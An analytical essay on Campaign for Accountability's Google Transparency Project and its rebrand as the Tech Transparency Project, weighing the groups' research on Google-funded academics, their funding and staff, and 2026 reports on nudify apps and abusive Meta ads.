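If the 150 indirectly funded papers are removed from the original list, 179 remain. That is still enough to support the claim that Google funded a large body of policy research, but not the claim that most authors hid the funding, because only 85 of the 179 papers (47 percent) lacked an acknowledgment.

Even 179 is probably too high a count of the papers Google paid for. The Journal analyzed CfA's data itself and counted roughly 100 policy papers funded by Google since 2009, most of which mentioned the funding. It counted another 100 or so whose authors got money from think tanks or research centers supported by Google and other technology companies, and most of those didn't mention the funding. The Journal didn't explain how it sorted the papers, but the gap between 100 and 179 is about what one would expect if it left out later work by past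 grantees.

In its answer to Google on the day of the release, Campaign for Accountability (CfA, 2017) described the list as "more than 325 academic papers paid for by the company," which its own table contradicts. When CfA reposted part of the Journal's story, it replaced the end of the passage about the count of 100 papers with an ellipsis. In the newswire copy, the missing words describe CfA as a group that has campaigned against Google with money from Google's rivals, and add that most of the 100 papers mentioned Google's funding.

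GTP's evidence about how Google used the research doesn't depend on the papers Google funded only indirectly. In written answers to Congress in 2011, Schmidt quoted a study by David Balto, a former FTC official, without mentioning that Google had paid for it. A year later, Google's lawyers cited a paper by Einer Elhauge of Harvard to the FTC's chairman and, according to GTP, did not disclose that Google had paid him. Whether the researchers usually disclosed their funding matters less in these cases, since Google knew whom it had funded and could have told the officials.

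Two of GTP's broader claims are harder to defend. It found 113 papers on antitrust, peaking in 2012 during the FTC's investigation, and suggested that Google had increased its funding in response. That fits Desai's account, but scholars also write more about a company when regulators are investigating it. GTP did not compare the peak with the number of antitrust papers that Google hadn't funded. GTP also described an "echo chamber" because 119 of the 329 papers cited at least one other paper on the list. Papers on the same few subjects would cite each other anyway, and GTP did not say whether it had excluded self-citations.

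### The 2019 database of awards

In December 2019 CfA released a second database, which avoided most of these arguments. Campaign for Accountability's *Google Transparency Project Releases Database of 3,000 Grants Awarded to Academic Researchers* (2019) gives the exact number of grants as 2,951. CfA took all of the records from Google's own website, where visitors couldn't search for a recipient by name. Google could hardly deny making grants it had listed itself, and CfA didn't have to decide whether a co-author, a former fellow or an unpaid affiliate counted as funded.

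The database covers far more researchers than the 2017 list but shows much less about policy. *Announcing the 2019 Google Faculty Research Award Recipients* (Johnson and Saei, 2020) described one of Google's main award programs as support for technical research in computer science, engineering and related fields. CfA argued that technical researchers could be useful to Google too, and named four Google-funded computer scientists who had signed a 2012 court brief supporting the company in its dispute over Google Books. A fifth signed it and received an award the following year. These are five people in a database of nearly 3,000 awards, and they may simply have agreed with Google.

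The database is complete only for the awards that Google chose to list on its website, though Stevens called it a "complete accounting" of Google's support for academics. It leaves out money that reached scholars through trade groups, think tanks or consulting firms. It also doesn't link awards to papers, so it can't show whether a researcher told readers about the money.

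## When did it become the Tech Transparency Project, and what changed?

Campaign for Accountability announced the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) on 4 March 2020, in a press release about TTP's first report, which covered child exploitation on Facebook. The group said that TTP "expands" the Google Transparency Project and would document the power of "all the major technology platforms."

CfA presented TTP as a new initiative built on GTP, but TTP's *About Us* page gives 2016 as the launch date and treats the two as one project. GTP's old reports are now on TTP's website under the new name. For example, the 2017 report on academics is now titled "TTP - Google Academics Inc.", though it keeps its original date. As a result, some writers credit TTP with work published before the name existed, as InfluenceWatch does with a 2019 report on Google's alliance with the Koch political network.

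CfA gave a general reason for the expansion, which was to hold large technology companies accountable, and said GTP had been "a lonely voice" when it began. TTP goes further in its mission statement, arguing that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple dominate daily life but face much less regulation than big companies in other industries, partly because they have built "influence machines" in Washington and other capitals. This is a better argument for studying all four than GTP ever gave for studying only Google.

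It doesn't explain the timing, however. CfA may have wanted to leave behind the reputation that Oracle's money had given GTP, and a ban on corporate donations would fit that motive. Or it may have thought Google was getting enough attention by then, since TTP says policymakers now scrutinize the company more. Both are guesses. InfluenceWatch calls the change a rebranding but has no evidence about the motive either.

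### Money

The launch release promised that TTP would take no money from corporations, a rule that would have excluded Oracle's contribution to GTP. TTP also names some of its funders, which CfA had refused to do in 2016:

- Omidyar Network
- Bohemian Foundation
- Kapor Center
- Craig Newmark Philanthropies
- Open Society Foundations
- David Magerman

At least three of these names (Open Society, Newmark and Magerman) were on the page by January 2021, when InfluenceWatch viewed it. TTP introduces the list with the word "including", so there may be other donors. The list gives no amounts or dates, and therefore doesn't show which few large donors supplied most of CfA's income in 2017 and 2018.

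TTP's self-imposed ban also applies only to TTP, not to the whole of CfA, which runs it. GTP argued in 2017 that money is fungible. By that reasoning, a company that paid for one of CfA's other campaigns would be helping TTP. The public record doesn't show whether any company does this.

The ban also doesn't cover people who made their fortunes in technology. The founders of eBay, Craigslist and the early software company Lotus are behind three of the listed funders. But taking their money is quite different from taking it from a company that is suing the target of the research.

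TTP's allies are a better guide to its positions than its donors are. TTP belongs to the Freedom from Facebook and Google coalition, which, according to InfluenceWatch, has petitioned the FTC to break up Facebook. TTP discloses its membership, but by belonging to the coalition it has taken a side on what regulators should do about two of the companies it investigates.

### People

The launch release quoted Daniel Stevens, then CfA's executive director, and didn't mention Katie Paul, who directs TTP today. Paul was director by January 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's profile. That August, when Fast Company put her on its yearly list of creative business people, Campaign for Accountability (2021) praised her leadership "over the past year". She therefore probably became director in 2020, but it isn't clear whether before or after the launch.

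Paul is an anthropologist. According to the Wilson Center's *Katie A. Paul*, she co-founded the Antiquities Trafficking and Heritage Anthropology Research (ATHAR) Project and was a founding member of the Alliance to Counter Crime Online, where she works on trafficking, terrorist financing and organized crime. InfluenceWatch describes ATHAR as a project she runs for CfA, but the Wilson Center lists it as part of a separate nonprofit, the Achilles Research Group.

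Her experience suits research on online crime and extremism better than it suits GTP's earlier work on lobbyists. But TTP's first report was already about crime, so if she joined after that, she didn't start the change of subject.

CfA itself changed leaders that summer. On 24 June, Stevens advertised his own post in *Government Accountability Nonprofit Seeks Executive Director to Lead Dynamic Team* (2020). He signed CfA's 24 July newsletter as executive director, but by 12 August Michelle Kuppersmith had the title, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2020), a release about Facebook. Kuppersmith had worked at Accountable.US, another watchdog, and had directed Equity Forward, which investigates opponents of reproductive rights. According to Campaign for Accountability's *Our Team* page, she oversees TTP, so Paul isn't solely in charge of it.

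Stevens placed the advertisement on a mailing list called "JobsthatareLEFT". This suggests that CfA expected to find its next leader among people on the political left, though one advertisement doesn't disprove its claim to be nonpartisan.

### From political influence to harm on platforms

GTP had mostly studied how Google influenced governments and experts. TTP's first report, *Broken Promises*, covered criminal activity on Facebook and how well the company was stopping it.

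For the Tech Transparency Project's report *Sexual Exploitation of Children on Facebook*, researchers wrote a program that collected every announcement mentioning Facebook from January 2013 to December 2019 on the US Justice Department's website for federal prosecutors. Analysts read these announcements and identified 366 criminal cases in which suspects had used Facebook to exploit children, for example by trading abuse images or contacting victims.

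Only 33 of the cases, or 9 percent, began with a tip from Facebook or from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house that passes companies' reports to the police. The others began with information from the public, other investigations or sting operations. The number of cases per quarter also rose, from at most 10 in 2013 to as many as 23 in 2019, though TTP noted that Facebook had gained many users in that time.

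TTP acknowledged that the Justice Department announces only notable cases and that its announcements don't cover prosecutions under state law. An announcement may also leave out how an investigation began, so 33 is best treated as a minimum. Because TTP searched only for Facebook, the figures can't show whether Facebook did worse than other platforms. GTP's count of White House meetings had the same weakness.

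Kari Paul covered the report for The Guardian in *Over 300 cases of child exploitation went unnoticed by Facebook* (2020). The headline overstates the findings. In 333 cases the investigation didn't start with a recorded tip, but Facebook may still have noticed some of the suspects, or reported them after the police had begun. According to AzVision's reprint of the article, Facebook did not respond to a request for comment on the findings. In a separate statement about a proposed law, Facebook said that keeping children safe online was a top priority.

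TTP also argued that Facebook reported more cases after March 2018, when Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a law that made platforms liable for sex trafficking by their users. Tips rose from fewer than one per quarter to more than three, and TTP thought the threat of lawsuits might explain the increase. That is possible, but many of the announcements concerned guilty pleas and sentences, which usually come long after the first tip. If TTP dated the tips by the announcements, some of the increase came from reports Facebook made before the law passed.

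Seven weeks later TTP turned to investigating extremism. Campaign for Accountability's *Vast Network of Right-Wing Extremists Use Private Facebook Groups to Organize* (2020) reported 125 Facebook groups devoted to the "boogaloo", a far-right term for a coming civil war. The groups had more than 72,000 members in total, nearly half of whom had joined in the previous 30 days. That total may count people who joined several groups more than once.

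Facebook restricted the movement in May and June and then banned a violent boogaloo network. TTP counts this as a success in *Facebook Cracks Down on 'Boogaloo' Extremists*. Its report may well have helped, but the ban also followed the arrests of alleged boogaloo members on terrorism and murder charges, which would have put pressure on Facebook anyway.

### Influence tracking continued

TTP continued GTP's earlier research and applied it to more companies. In July 2020 it used a public-records request to obtain a document that revealed a multistate consumer protection investigation of Apple. It later extended GTP's revolving-door research to a whole industry, counting 235 examples of former officials with ties to the cryptocurrency industry, according to Campaign for Accountability.

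The largest of these projects is a database of groups that technology companies fund. Campaign for Accountability's *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (11 August 2021) described more than 700 groups that had received money from Google, Facebook or Amazon since 2015. CfA planned to add Apple in the following months, along with information from tax returns and news reports.

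The first version relied on the companies' own disclosures, which made it as hard to dispute as the 2019 database of Google's awards. But a company that discloses less will appear to fund less. CfA noted that Google supported many more groups in 2018 and 2019, around the time California passed a privacy law, and that Amazon's contributions surged a year later as Congress discussed antitrust reform. Those increases may reflect lobbying, or the companies may have disclosed more of their funding.

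All three companies had funded 58 of the groups, including the associations of both Republican and Democratic governors. Kuppersmith said the companies were betting that they could pay for groups that would support them. But the database also includes the American Antitrust Institute, which generally favors stricter competition law, so being listed doesn't prove that a group supports the companies. To find out, a reader has to check what the group has said about them.

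TTP also continued to target Eric Schmidt. In December 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, it reported that he had used several nonprofits to pay the salaries of Biden administration officials, including some at the FTC. Paul told Politico that Schmidt appeared to be "systematically abusing" little-known programs, but she asked whether he was doing it for Google, where he was still a major shareholder, or for his own investments. The payments are more direct evidence of a connection than GTP's meeting counts were, but they don't show which of the two he meant to benefit.

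In 2026 TTP published influence reports on Apple and on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Apple report, published in April, said that Apple wanted the US government's help to sell more Apple Watches as health monitors, which sounds like ordinary lobbying. In August TTP accused Meta of using tactics from the United States to undermine other countries' plans to ban children under 16 from social media. Many of the headlines in *TTP in the News* were about Meta paying influencers, some of them parents, to promote its accounts for teenagers. Whether this was astroturfing depends on whether the influencers told their followers who was paying them.

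### "Nudify" apps in the Apple and Google stores

Much of TTP's work in 2026 was about "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. On 27 January, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report: Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (2026) announced that TTP had found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualized images of women without their consent. Google's rules forbid apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material."

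According to an app analytics firm, people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, of which the stores take a share. Some people may have downloaded the apps for harmless edits, so these totals don't measure how many people made nude images. The counts for the two stores also overlap. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* mentions one app, DreamFace, that was in both, rated for ages 13 and up at Google and nine and up at Apple.

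In April TTP looked at how people find the apps. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress" returned them in both stores. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report: Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (2026) added that the stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested further search terms. This finding was more serious than January's because a store can miss a bad app among many thousands, but it designs its own search suggestions and sells its own advertising.

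Google said it investigates reported violations and takes "appropriate action", while Apple reportedly declined to comment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. In July, San Francisco demanded that both companies remove nudify apps. On 19 October, TTP reported that the stores' safeguards did little to keep young teenagers away from these apps.

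### Abusive advertisements on Meta's platforms

On 8 September, the Tech Transparency Project's (TTP) *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* identified 332 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2026 that contained child sexual abuse imagery. Most used AI to alter a photograph of a child. TTP traced several of the photographs to real children and reported all the advertisements to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

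The researchers used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive. It keeps advertisements that ran in the European Union or the United Kingdom for a year, but most of those shown only in the United States disappear as soon as they stop running. TTP could have missed many of these, although 262 of the 332 advertisements it found had also run in the United States. The archive doesn't give the number of viewers for most countries, but it listed more than 29,000 people reached in the EU and 6,800 in the UK, a combined average of about 108 per advertisement.

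Of the 332 advertisements, 298 led to AI image or video apps in the Apple and Google stores, most of them made by developers in China. Three of Meta's authorized advertising agencies in China had placed some of the others. This is worse for Meta than advertisements from anonymous accounts, because Meta had chosen these agencies as partners and given them awards.

TTP also tested Meta's system for reporting advertisements by reporting 129 that were still running. Meta took at least a week to review them. It replied that 73 didn't break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56.

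Meta did not answer TTP's questions, but its spokesman Andy Stone told Bloomberg that the company doesn't tolerate child exploitation, that it had already removed many of the ads, and that the people behind them keep changing tactics. Stone also said that most of the ads had been shown fewer than 200 times and that the advertisers had spent less than $5,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), which carried the story.

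Those numbers are plausible, given TTP's own figures for Europe, and they make it hard to argue that Meta allowed the advertisements for the money. They don't explain why Meta's reviewers approved the advertisements or why it rejected TTP's reports. Meta had removed 183 of the advertisements by 1 September, and it removed the other 149 within hours of hearing from TTP on 2 September. It also changed the notices on 113 advertisements to say that they had broken its rules on child exploitation. The notices had previously cited rules about adult content or given no specific reason. The correction strongly supports TTP's description of those 113, since it came from the company under investigation.

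TTP had given Wired an early batch of 53 ads in August, and Meta had replied that many predated its new detection technology. Clauw (2026), in *TTP Report: Meta Ran Hundreds of Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, said hundreds more ran after that reply. Some of the 332 ads dated back to February, so the total doesn't measure how well the new technology worked.

Apple removed three apps that TTP had traced, which were the only ones from a group with the same design still in its store. It said that the developers had added the nudify features after the apps passed review. Google suspended all the apps that TTP had flagged.

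### Which companies get the most attention

TTP says it covers all the major technology companies, but its coverage is uneven. Its *Amazon* page listed only four reports in October 2024, the latest from August 2023. Only one was mainly about Amazon, and it dealt with the data that the company's products collect. The others were about lobbying and appointments involving several companies. Of the headlines that TTP collected between early February and early October 2026, well over a hundred named Meta and none named Amazon.

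The older part of the site is still mostly about Google. Nine of the ten databases and other tools on the Tech Transparency Project's *Our Tools* page are only about Google. The site's menu has headings for Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon and cryptocurrency, but none for Microsoft or for Oracle, GTP's one confirmed corporate funder. A missing heading doesn't prove that TTP has ignored a company. X has no heading either, but TTP has investigated it over paid accounts for sanctioned Iranian officials.

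Some of this imbalance arises because Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X publish what their users post, which gives researchers more material on extremism and abuse than Amazon's shop does. Meta's Ad Library also lets outsiders examine advertisements they couldn't otherwise see. A company with fewer public records may get less attention from TTP even if it behaves no better.
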